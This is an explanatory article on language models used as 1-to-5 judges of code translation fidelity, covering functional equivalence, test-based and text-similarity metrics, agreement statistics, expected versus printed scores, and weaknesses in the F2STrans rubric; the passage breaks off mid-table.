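# Language models as 1-to-5 judges of code translation fidelity, and the reliability of their scores

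## What is a language model judge of code translation, and what does it stand in for?

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it still does the same thing. Organisations mostly do it to leave languages that few people still write, and it can be expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, to Java, according to *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020). Large language models can now draft such translations in seconds, but someone still has to check whether the drafts are correct.

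An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate an output, in this case a code translation. It grades fidelity, meaning how well the translation keeps the behaviour, logic and structure of the original program. People previously used test suites, text-comparison formulas and human experts for this, and turned to models because each of these has gaps.

### When two programs do the same thing

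Lachaux and colleagues give a small example of a translation going wrong. The source is a C++ function that averages two whole numbers, and a model turned it into Python:

```
C++:     int compute_average(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
Python:  def compute_average(a, b): return (a + b) / 2
```

The two lines do the arithmetic with the same symbols, so the translation preserves the structure, but it changes the behaviour. C++ drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1, while Python's `/` keeps the fraction and gives 1.5. A translation can also keep the results but lose the original structure, as when a translator replaces a hand-written sorting loop with a call to the target language's built-in sort. A fidelity score may reflect either kind of loss.

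The name for the behavioural part is functional equivalence. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, treat a program as a function from inputs to outputs. If $x$ is the source, $y$ the translation and $D(x)$ the set of all valid inputs to the source, the two are functionally equivalent when

$$y(t) = x(t) \quad \text{for every } t \in D(x).$$

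*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for programs in different languages. The definition covers only valid inputs, so if the specification allows only positive numbers, a translation that behaves differently on negative ones is still equivalent to its source. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) gives a stricter version that also requires the programs to terminate on the same inputs.

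Two programs can solve the same problem without being equivalent. In *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Dijkstra's algorithm and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which both find shortest paths through a network. When several paths tie for shortest, the two algorithms can return different correct answers.

No general procedure can decide functional equivalence. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that answers a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A rough argument shows why. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, discards its result and returns 0. This second program is equivalent to a bare "return 0" exactly when P always finishes. A universal equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is the halting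 problem and cannot be solved by any algorithm.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular pairs of programs. Tools for such proofs exist, but Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, who built the evaluation system for IBM's COBOL translator, judged them too limited for languages as different as COBOL and Java (*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, 2025). Disproving equivalence is much easier, since one valid input for which the two programs give different outputs is enough.

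### Tests, reference translations and experts

The most direct check is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare what comes out. Lachaux and colleagues turned this into a metric called computational accuracy: the share of translations whose outputs match on every test input. A translation that gets nine inputs out of ten right counts as wrong, exactly like one that does not compile. For $N$ translations, where $T_i$ is the set of test inputs for the $i$-th,

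$$\text{computational accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_i(t) = x_i(t) \text{ for all } t \in T_i}{N}.$$

The study's own set-up ran each function on ten random inputs and compared the translation with a human-written version of the same function in the target language, used in place of the source.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that passing a test suite shows identical behaviour only on the inputs tested, however many there are. For the averaging function, Lachaux and colleagues list a second Python version, with `//` in place of `/`, as a correct translation, and it does return 1 for 1 and 2. But `//` rounds down, whereas C++ rounds towards zero, so the average of −1 and −2 is −1 in C++ and −2 in Python. A test suite will miss this difference unless it includes a pair of numbers with a negative odd sum. Whether the difference is an error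 depends on whether negative numbers are valid inputs.

Badly chosen inputs can make a test nearly worthless. One function in the same collection checks whether a string of digits is divisible by 13. Given random letters, it could well return "false" every time, and then a translation that always returns "false" would pass. To deal with this, Lachaux and colleagues also drew strings made up only of digits and checked by hand the functions whose output never varied.

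Testing also requires somebody to write the tests, which can contain faults of their own, and to set up compilers, libraries and data for both languages. This work was the main obstacle for the IBM team, whose system translates one COBOL paragraph at a time. A paragraph can't run by itself, and building a test environment for each one takes too much labour. The alternative is to run whole programs, but then every paragraph has to be right at once. With ten paragraphs at 90% accuracy each, that happens only about a third of the time. Passing a test also doesn't show that people can read the new code.

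Text comparison avoids running anything. It needs a reference translation, normally one that a person has written, and measures how much the new translation resembles it. Three such metrics come up again and again:

- BLEU, borrowed from the translation of human languages, measures how many short runs of up to four tokens (words and symbols) the translation shares with the reference, with a penalty for being too short.
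- CodeBLEU, from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, is a weighted sum of BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives the language's keywords extra weight, the overlap between the two programs' syntax trees, and the overlap in how values flow from variable to variable.
- ChrF++, from Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, combines precision and recall over runs of up to six characters and up to two words, with recall counting for more.

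All three measure resemblance, and a small change in text can cause a large change in behaviour. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function for the mean of an array, where the candidate returns the variable `x` and the reference returns `y`. The candidate is wrong, but it gets a BLEU score above 95 out of 100 and a perfect match on syntax. A correct program also gets a lower BLEU score if it names a local variable differently from the reference. CodeBLEU does better on both examples because it compares data flow, but it still depends on the reference, and a program usually has many correct translations. Froimovich and colleagues observe that comparing a translation properly with a reference may require proving that the two programs are equivalent, which is the original problem.

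Expert review is the most complete of the older methods. Someone who knows both languages can notice the `//` problem without running anything, say how serious it is, and comment on readability as well. But experts are slow and expensive, and few of them know old languages such as COBOL. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *From Code to Courtroom* that experts get tired, which lowers the quality of their reviews. Experts also disagree with one another, so even a careful human score has some error.

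### What the judge receives and returns

An LLM judge mainly stands in for a human expert. He et al. describe it as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to be evaluated and, optionally, a reference. For code translation, the item is the source code together with its translation, and the criteria are often a rubric that describes what each score means. The function returns a result, such as a score, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In this basic form, the judge reads the two programs without running them, so it needs no compiler or test data, and usually no reference translation.

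The judge also stands in for tests when people use its score to decide whether a translation works. This is a different job, and a model might be good at only one of the two. Froimovich and colleagues combined automatic checkers that are precise but narrow with model judges that cover more but make more mistakes. They wanted the evaluation to produce a list of problems and an estimate of the human work needed to fix them, which a pass or fail result alone doesn't provide.

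The two main methods of judging are individual scoring and pairwise comparison. In individual scoring, the judge grades one translation by itself, as with the published prompt that Zhang and colleagues used to grade pairs of programs from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two translations of the same source or declares a tie. Both methods go back to early work on chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a prompt for comparing conversations and another for grading a single assistant's answer from 1 to 10 with a reference answer provided.

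A comparison shows only which of two translations is better, so a broken translation can still win or tie if the other is broken too. Comparison suits questions like which of two translation systems to buy. Individual scoring is better when each translation has to meet a minimum standard, but it is harder for the judge because a 4 has to mean the same thing from one program to the next. Scores can be turned into comparisons afterwards. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with their human ratings in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, calling a pair a tie when the scores differed by less than half a point.

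### Correlation and agreement

To find out whether a judge can replace an expert, researchers have both score the same translations and then compare the two sets of numbers. The usual measures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. (Some papers, Wang and colleagues' among them, multiply them by 100.)

Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a rising straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the scores' ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two raters order the translations. Kendall correlation also measures agreement on order, but it compares translations two at a time. It equals the number of pairs of translations that both raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Many translations get the same score on a five-point scale, and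 common versions of the formula adjust for these ties.

None of the three correlations measures whether the judge and the expert give the same scores. Suppose an expert scores three translations 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. All three correlations equal 1, because the order is identical and the points lie exactly on a line, but each of the judge's scores is one point higher than the expert's. Under a rule that accepts any translation scoring 4 or more, the expert accepts one translation and the judge accepts two.

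Other statistics do pick this up. Cohen's kappa starts from the share of items on which two raters agree, $p_o$, and corrects it for the share on which they would agree by luck, $p_e$, given how often each of them uses each score:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. If a judge and an expert each accept 90 of 100 translations and give the same verdict on 90, their raw agreement is 90%. But two raters who each accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is only 0.44. For graded scores, weighted kappa treats a disagreement of one level as less serious than a disagreement of three.

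Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1. It can handle more than two raters and missing scores. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the translations, rather than from differences between raters and noise. Its "consistency" form ignores a constant gap between raters, while its "absolute agreement" form counts the gap as error. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation without naming the form, readers can't tell whether such a gap was counted.

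The example below applies each statistic to three items, which the expert scored 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scored 3, 4 and 5. A real study would need far more items, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.57 |
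| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Share of identical scores | 0.00 |

A constant gap like this one does little harm if someone notices it, because they can subtract a point from every score. The danger is that people will take a high correlation to mean they can use the judge's scores without correction.

Tests either pass or fail a translation, so comparing a judge with test results requires different measures. Sensitivity is the share of correct translations that the judge accepts, so low sensitivity means many false fails. Specificity is the share of wrong translations that it rejects, so low specificity means many false passes. (Some papers treat wrong translations as the class to detect, which swaps the two names.) Accuracy alone can hide either problem. If 90 of 100 translations are correct, a judge that accepts everything has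 90% accuracy and 100% sensitivity, but zero specificity.

With a 1-to-5 score, the false-pass and false-fail figures both depend on the cut-off the user chooses. Raising it from 4 to 5 can't add false passes or remove false fails. For a bank moving its payment system to another programming language, a false fail takes up some of a programmer's time, while a false pass may put a bug into production.

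## How does the 1-to-5 prompt work, and how is the score computed?

The 1-to-5 prompt comes from an appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper on F2STrans, their method for training small language models to translate between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. F2STrans uses the judge only at an early stage, to help choose the pairs of programs that the translation model learns from. The prompt isn't specific to that use, so anyone can use it to score a pair of programs.

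### What the judge reads

The prompt has blanks for the two languages, the source code and the translated code. It asks the model to rate the translation from 1 to 5 and describes each level, roughly as follows.

| Score | The translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | differs a lot from the source in logic, structure or implementation, and "would likely not work as intended" |
| 2 | works, but has "noticeable differences" in logic, style or structure |
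| 3 | is mostly similar, with small differences or optimizations that leave the overall function alone |
| 4 | is very close, with "minor, non-critical deviations" in style or structure |
| 5 | is "highly consistent" with the source in logic and structure, and works as intended |

The prompt then gives the two programs and ends with the line "Score:". It contains nothing else, so the judge sees no graded examples. The score descriptions also mix behaviour with style, which makes some translations hard to score.

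The prompt ends with "Score:", which leads the judge to give a digit immediately, without writing any reasoning first. It therefore can't step through a loop on a sample input, as a careful reviewer might. But this method takes little compute. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one, so a single pass over the prompt produces the probabilities of all five digits, and the judge doesn't have to write anything.

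Some other judges of code translation have to give reasons. One of the COBOL-to-Java prompts in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) requires the judge to write a justification between two markers. In *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, returns a score between 0 and 1 with a short justification.

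### From five probabilities to one score

The simplest result to use is the digit that the judge writes, called the printed score. Zhang and colleagues used the expected score instead. This is the average of all five scores, with each one weighted by its probability. If $s_k$ is the log-likelihood that the judge gives to the label $k$, then

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k).$$

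The exponential turns each log-likelihood back into a probability, and the division makes the five probabilities add up to 1. The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as a line break or the word "The". Suppose the digits 1 to 5 get probabilities of 0.045, 0.09, 0.135, 0.36 and 0.27, which add up to 0.9. Multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results gives 3.42, which is too low only because a tenth of the probability went to other tokens. Dividing each probability by 0.9 first gives the probabilities in row A below, and a score of 3.80.

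| Translation | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4 | 3.80 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.18 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.50 |

(These are invented numbers. The printed score here is the most probable digit, which is what a judge writes when it doesn't pick its words at random.)

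A and B both get a printed score of 4, but the judge assigns a 30% probability to a score of 3 or less for A and only 15% for B, so B's expected score is 0.38 higher. The two methods can also rank translations differently. C has the highest printed score of the three because its most likely digit is 5, but the judge also assigns a 20% probability to a 1, so C's expected score is the lowest.

Averaging loses information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce an expected score of 3.0. The first score may reflect a harmless optimization, and the second a line that is either fine or a serious bug. Someone deciding whether to put the code into production would want to see the probability of a 1 as well as the average.

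### Choosing training pairs

To train a translation model, Zhang and colleagues needed many pairs of programs in different languages that do the same thing in the same way. They took them from programming-contest sites such as Codeforces, where thousands of people post solutions to the same problems in whatever language they like. Two correct solutions can still use different algorithms, so the team narrowed the choice in three steps:

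1. Jina, an embedding model, turned each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs got similar lists. For each source program it retrieved the ten closest solutions in the target language.
2. The judge scored these candidates with the 1-to-5 prompt. It was Qwen 7B, a model with seven billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of 2024.
3. The team ran the best-scoring pairs on identical inputs and kept only those whose outputs matched exactly, a check known as differential testing.

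This left about 5,000 pairs for each of the 20 translation directions, or roughly 100,000 in all.

In this use, two contestants wrote the two programs independently, but the prompt called the second a translation of the first. They had submitted both as solutions to the same problem, so most of the programs presumably worked, and the judge would have had few broken ones to catch. It mainly had to separate solutions that took the same approach from solutions that didn't. The paper calls the result a "relevance" score, which describes it better than "translation quality" does.

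The judge in F2STrans compared programs that probably worked and rated how closely they resembled each other. Using the prompt on real machine translations is nearly the opposite task, because they usually follow the source closely and the user needs to know whether they contain a mistake. Success at rating resemblance is weak evidence that the judge can find mistakes.

The judge also did not grade the finished models. Zhang and colleagues measured those by computational accuracy, and checked style with a formula that compares variable names, library calls and code structure with those in a human translation. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* also excludes its GPT-5-mini judge from the final benchmark scores, and uses it to help build training targets for a reward model.

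### Results with parts of the method removed

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues trained translation models without it, starting from two base models, Qwen 0.5B and StarCoder 3B. They evaluated the models on CodeNet, whose programs date from 2020 or earlier, and on their own benchmark, built from contest problems from mid-2024. The numbers are computational accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 20 translation directions.

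| Training method | Qwen 0.5B, CodeNet | Qwen 0.5B, new benchmark | StarCoder 3B, CodeNet | StarCoder 3B, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.9 | 62.1 | 86.7 | 72.9 |
| Without the judge | 77.5 | 59.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 |
| Without pair selection | 75.5 | 57.5 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| Without differential testing | 78.2 | 60.2 | 85.8 | 71.0 |

In the "without the judge" version, the team trained on the pair that Jina ranked first. In the "without pair selection" version, they picked a random pair of solutions to the same problem, using neither Jina's ranking nor the judge's.

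Removing the judge, a small model that reads each pair once, lowered results by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Removing pair selection entirely lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points, so the judge accounts for between two fifths and four fifths of the gain from selection, depending on the column.

Removing the judge also hurt the results more than removing the tests did, in all four columns. But the tests ran only on pairs the judge had already rated highest, and two programs that use the same algorithm in the same way usually produce the same outputs, so the tests had fewer pairs left to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than the tests at finding pairs that behave alike. Zhang and colleagues themselves call comparing outputs the most effective way to check that two programs behave the same.

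Some of the smaller differences could be luck. CodeNet has 200 programs for each direction, or 4,000 translations, so the 0.7 points that Qwen 0.5B lost without differential testing amount to 28 translations. The table gives one figure per version and doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team trained the same model twice. The evidence that the judge helps is stronger, because the loss without it is larger and appears with both models and on both benchmarks. On the new benchmark, which has 20,000 translations, Qwen 0.5B lost 2.6 points without the judge, or 520 translations.

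There is decent evidence that the score helps to choose training data, but there is none in the paper that any particular score is accurate, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ratings. To choose the best of ten candidates, the judge only has to put them in roughly the right order. Its choices would be the same if all its scores differed from an expert's by the same amount. The paper also doesn't report how often pairs with high scores later failed the differential tests, which would have been a direct check on accuracy.

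### The 2026 replacement

The same group dropped the prompt in its next system, SwiftTrans (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation*). SwiftTrans generates ten translations of each source program and needs a judge to find the best one. The translations may differ by only a few tokens, and such small differences are hard for models to detect.

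Their new judge makes pairwise comparisons. It is given the source, one translation and a list of the edits that would turn it into another candidate, and it answers yes or no on whether the edits improve correctness or efficiency. The team also trained the judge for this task, which F2STrans had not done. With Qwen2.5-3B as the model, the complete system reached 88.9% computational accuracy on a benchmark of contest problems from 2025. Accuracy was 87.3% without the list of edits and 86.1% with an untrained judge.

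The follow-up also found that programs translated by F2STrans run slowly. Averaged over three benchmarks, those from its 7B version took 731 milliseconds, against 528 for GPT-5 with a plain translation prompt and 292 for the 7B version of SwiftTrans. The 2026 paper attributes the slowness to F2STrans's emphasis on keeping the logical structure of the source, which also preserves any inefficiency in it. The 1-to-5 prompt encourages this by giving a close structural copy a 5 and an optimized version a 3. The later style training in F2STrans also encourages it, and nobody has measured how much of the slowness comes from the judge.

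### Why five levels, and why not the printed digit?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of levels on the scale, again evaluating each version by how well the trained model translated. Performance rose as they went beyond two levels, peaked at around five and then fell. They suggest that too many levels may confuse the judge.

The peak may be weak evidence for five levels in particular. Each scale needs its own descriptions, and the paper prints only the five-level version, so some of the difference could come from the wording. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found no single best scale. It tested scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with small open models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation between human languages. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, each of the five scales came first at least once. Choosing the scale on a separate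 set of human-rated examples gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.187 with human scores, compared with 0.149 for always using 1–5 and 0.181 for always using 1–10. None of these tasks involved code, but the results are a reason to try more than one scale before settling on five levels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the five levels with the printed score instead of the expected score. The trained model did worse than with the expected score, but better than with binary labels. They conclude that the probabilities contain more information than the printed score.

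With ten candidates and only five possible scores, several candidates will often share the highest score, and the team picked among these at random. Expected scores rarely tie, so they almost always identify a single winner. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the probabilities break ties better than chance does. Other studies of expected scores found less favourable results when each translation has to clear a fixed standard.

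### Expected and printed scores in other studies

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the expected score and the printed score, using pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already marked the better one. In the set-up closest to the 1-to-5 prompt, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A winner that matched people's choice earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. Across four judge models and several set-ups, the expected score was more accurate than the printed score in 92 of 120 cases.

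Their figures also let us calculate how much of the gain comes from ties. The table shows results for separate scoring, without written reasoning, on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy, printed | Accuracy, expected | Pairs tied on printed score | Accuracy of expected score on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

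A tie counts as 50% correct, so replacing GPT-4o's ties with choices that are right 72% of the time adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. Where the printed scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A longer scale didn't make the printed score more accurate, though it seems like an easier way to avoid ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let the judges score from 1 to 99, GPT-4o tied slightly more often (20% of pairs) and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama tied less often (24%) but was no more accurate. Perhaps the models keep reusing a few numbers.

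When the judges explained their reasoning before scoring, their probabilities bunched up around one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This leaves the expected score with less information to add to the printed score. GPT-4o's expected score was slightly less accurate with reasoning (87.4%) than without it (88.0%), while its printed score was slightly more accurate with it (85.1% against 84.0%). Ending the 1-to-5 prompt with "Score:" therefore suits the expected score, but asking for reasons first might work better for printed scores. The study tried only one way of asking for reasoning in each set-up. About a third of the RewardBench pairs are programs, but the paper's main table includes them in a wider "Reasoning" category and gives no separate result for code. With code, reasoning could include tracing what a program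 does on a given input, which may improve accuracy more than the lost spread reduces it.

Expected scores help most with ranking. They do less to bring a judge's scores close to human scores, as results in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) show. *TrustJudge* first tests consistency by measuring how often a judge's separate scores for two answers contradict its verdict when it compares them directly. On a five-point scale, switching to expected scores cut the contradictions from 23.3% to 17.1% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 25.5% for GPT-4o, but only from 24.4% to 24.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ties inflate the figures from before the switch, because two equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison picks a winner.

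They then tested which score was closer to a human-checked one. On the five-point scale, the expected score was closer about half the time (45% to 57%, depending on the judge). Part of the reason may be that the paper's formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues apply it to their logarithms. This pulls every score towards the middle of the scale. Translation A above would get 3.16 instead of 3.80, and B would get 3.24 instead of 4.18. B still scores higher than A in this example, but a rule that accepts scores of 3.5 or more would now reject both.

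There is also a mathematical reason to expect mixed results. Suppose human raters would give a translation the score $Y$, which varies from rater to rater, and we have to guess it with a single number $a$. The average squared error of the guess is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-a\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a$ equals the raters' average. Liu and colleagues use this identity to show that the expected score is the best single summary if the judge's probabilities match how people actually score. If the aim is to hit the exact human grade as often as possible, the best guess under the same condition is the most probable label, which is the printed score. Both results depend on the judge's probabilities being realistic. If a judge gives 90% to a 5 when people would choose 5 half the time, the average will be wrong as well, and two decimal places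 make it look more precise than it is.

Liu and colleagues found that expected scores matched the human ranking better in most runs. Their study, from October 2026, is the most recent of the three, but its main comparisons use models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The other two studies used models from 2024 or earlier, apart from one small reasoning model from early 2025. The three studies therefore don't establish how much a frontier model from late 2026 would gain from expected scores. A judge that rarely gives tied scores or spreads its probability over several scores would gain little.

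### Judges that hide their probabilities

Computing an expected score requires access to the judge's token probabilities. Users can read all of them with an open model such as Qwen 7B, but a commercial service may show only some. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of judges that answer yes or no, uses an interface that shows the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

This limit has little effect on a five-point scale, because a digit missing from the list can't be more probable than the twentieth token. If that token has a probability of 0.001 and the missing digit is 1, including the digit would lower an expected score of 3.80 by less than 0.003. Errors are more likely to arise because the same digit can occur as more than one token, for instance with and without a space in front. *Auditing the Judge* handles the equivalent problem by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that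 stand for the same verdict, which also works for digits.

If a service returns only text, users have to rely on the printed score or average several runs at several times the cost. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to combine the verdicts of six judges into one score, and tested it with different information from the judges. Its average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.263 with printed scores alone, 0.310 with expected scores alone, and 0.367 with both. Adding further details of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it only to 0.378. These results suggest that a service could give users most of the benefit of the probabilities by returning the expected score alongside the printed one.

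When a model reasons at length before answering, the probabilities of the final digit may cluster on a single score, even if the service shows them, because the model computes them after its reasoning has already led towards one answer. This clustering occurred in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments with short explanations. Wang, Song and colleagues tried one reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It gave contradictory judgements on 59% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Their scoring method reduced this to 49%. However, one small model from early 2025 is a poor guide to current reasoning models.

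The final number doesn't show which of these choices were made. A 4.2 in a results table could be one translation's expected score or the average of many printed scores, and the two have different errors. Liu and colleagues recommend that papers state the range of the scale, how they extracted the score, and whether an expected score came from token probabilities or from printed labels.

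## What do the five levels measure, and how else can the scale be worded?

The descriptions of the five levels define what a score means, however users extract it. They cover both how the translated code behaves and how closely it resembles the source. The grid below shows which level fits each combination.

| | Resembles the source | Differs noticeably from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 3, 4 or 5 | 2 |
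| Doesn't work | no level | 1 |

Only level 1 describes code that fails. Levels 2 and 5 both describe code that works, and levels 3 and 4 allow only harmless differences. A working translation's score, from 2 to 5, therefore depends only on how closely it resembles the source. No level describes a translation that follows the source closely but fails. This is a serious gap, because machine translations usually follow the source closely, even when they have bugs.

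These are criticisms of the prompt's wording, not findings from Zhang and colleagues. Their experiments didn't test how a judge grades a translation that fits none of the descriptions.

### A near-copy with a bug

*Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) describes a bug that belongs in the empty cell. The `%` operator gives the remainder after a division. With negative numbers, the result takes the sign of the divisor in Python but the sign of the number being divided in C and Java. So −7 % 10 is 3 in Python and −7 in C. A translation that copies the operator runs without an error message and returns the wrong number.

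Suppose a Python function keeps track of a dial with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Seven steps back from 0 should lead to position 3. Here are two translations into C:

```
Python:        def position(n): return n % 10
C, copied:     int position(int n) { return n % 10; }
C, corrected:  int position(int n) { int r = n % 10; if (r < 0) r += 10; return r; }
```

| | Result for 7 | Result for −7 | Grade from the five levels | Behaviour alone |
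|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python source | 7 | 3 | | |
| C, copied | 7 | −7 | none fits | fail |
| C, corrected | 7 | 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | pass |

The copied version doesn't fit the definition of a 5, which requires code that works as intended, or of a 1, which requires code that differs a lot from the source. The judge still has to give it a number, so the copy gets a 5 if the judge scores it on resemblance to the source and a 1 if the judge scores it on its failure to work.

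The corrected version gives the right answer for every input, but it has a variable and a branch that the source lacks. The judge could call this a noticeable difference in structure (2), a minor difference that doesn't affect functionality (3) or a minor deviation in structure (4). So a judge that scores by resemblance to the source will rate the wrong translation higher than the right one, by as much as three points.

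A judge could also give the copy a 3. Level 3 allows differences that don't affect "overall functionality", and a function that is right for every positive number might seem to qualify. The word "works" is just as vague, since it could mean that the program runs or that it gives the same results as the source.

If `n` counts items in a warehouse and can never be negative, both C versions are functionally equivalent to the source. The copy should then score 5, and the extra branch is unnecessary. The prompt has no place to state the valid inputs, so the judge has to infer them from the code.

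A literal translation can also be wrong because of rounding. Rabbi and colleagues point out that `round(2.5)` gives 2 in Python, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, whereas C, C++ and Java typically round them away from zero, giving 3.

### Low scores for correct translations

Some correct translations have to look different from the source. Python's `eval()` function, which runs a piece of text as code, has no direct counterpart in Java or C++, so a translator has to build a replacement. In an example from Froimovich and colleagues, a single COBOL statement writes a customer's record to a file, while the Java version needs several lines to set up the file first. The COBOL program then checks a return code to see whether the write failed, while the Java program catches an exception. Even a perfect Java version differs noticeably in structure, so a judge that reads the rubric literally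 would give it a 2, only one point more than code that doesn't work.

A translator may also deliberately depart from the source, such as by replacing a hand-written loop with a library function that any Java programmer would use. The rubric assigns this a 3 if the judge sees it as an optimization and a 2 if the judge sees it as a different solution, so it can't earn a 5 even if the new code is much better.

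Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart because both describe a translation with small, harmless differences. They seem to differ mainly in that level 4 allows only differences in style and structure, while level 3 also allows optimizations. If a translator turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, both descriptions fit. This overlap has little effect on a ranking, but it can matter a lot to someone who accepts only translations that score 4 or more.

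The steps between the levels aren't equal. Going from 1 to 2 can mean going from broken code to working code, while going from 4 to 5 may mean only a closer match in layout. Averaging counts both as one point. Suppose one system translates ten programs and stays very close to the originals. Nine of the translations deserve a 5, and one fails and gets a 1. A second system translates all ten correctly but changes their structure slightly, so each deserves a 4. The first system averages 4.6 and the second 4.0, although only the second produced ten working programs.

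### The case for one score

The mixed scale does suit the job Zhang and colleagues gave it. They used it before running the tests, to find pairs that solved a problem in the same way. The copied `n % 10` could get a 5 from the judge and still fail those tests if the inputs included a suitable negative number. Two separate scores would have been less convenient, because the team would have had to combine them to choose the best candidate.

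Resemblance to the source may also be valuable in itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that translations which lose the source's structure and variable names burden developers, and they cite a programming handbook's claim that reading poorly structured code often takes longer than rewriting it. Their argument only partly supports the rubric, because code can be well structured without being structured like the source.

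How useful a close copy is depends on who will read it. Programmers who have maintained the original for twenty years will find their way around it quickly, but a Java programmer hired to replace them may find it baffling. Froimovich and colleagues mention a nickname, "JOBOL", for Java that is really COBOL in Java syntax. Such code would score well under the 1-to-5 prompt, although IBM designed its translator to avoid producing it.

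Resemblance to the source may also help with correctness. Zhang and colleagues examined translations by the untrained StarCoder 3B that failed to compile. The first stage of their training, which used the pairs chosen by the judge and the tests, fixed 31% of these errors. Adding the second stage, which trained the model to keep the source's style, raised this to 52%. They suggest that a model that keeps the source's style avoids slips such as using an undeclared variable. But the second stage also added about 10,000 examples per language pair, built around tested translations from a much larger model, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing more good code.

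### The case for separate scores

Behaviour and resemblance can rank translation systems differently, as other results from Zhang and colleagues show. Their style formula, which compares each translation with a human one, is called CSSim:

$$\text{CSSim} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{names}} + d_{\text{calls}} + d_{\text{structure}}}{3}.$$

The first two distances measure how much editing would turn one program's variable names and library calls into the other's. The third does the same for the programs' syntax trees. All three run from 0 to 1. On the team's own benchmark, two systems had the following results, in per cent:

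| System | Computational accuracy | CSSim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one attempt to fix its own bugs | 68.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 0.5B, trained with F2STrans | 62.1 | 80.7 |

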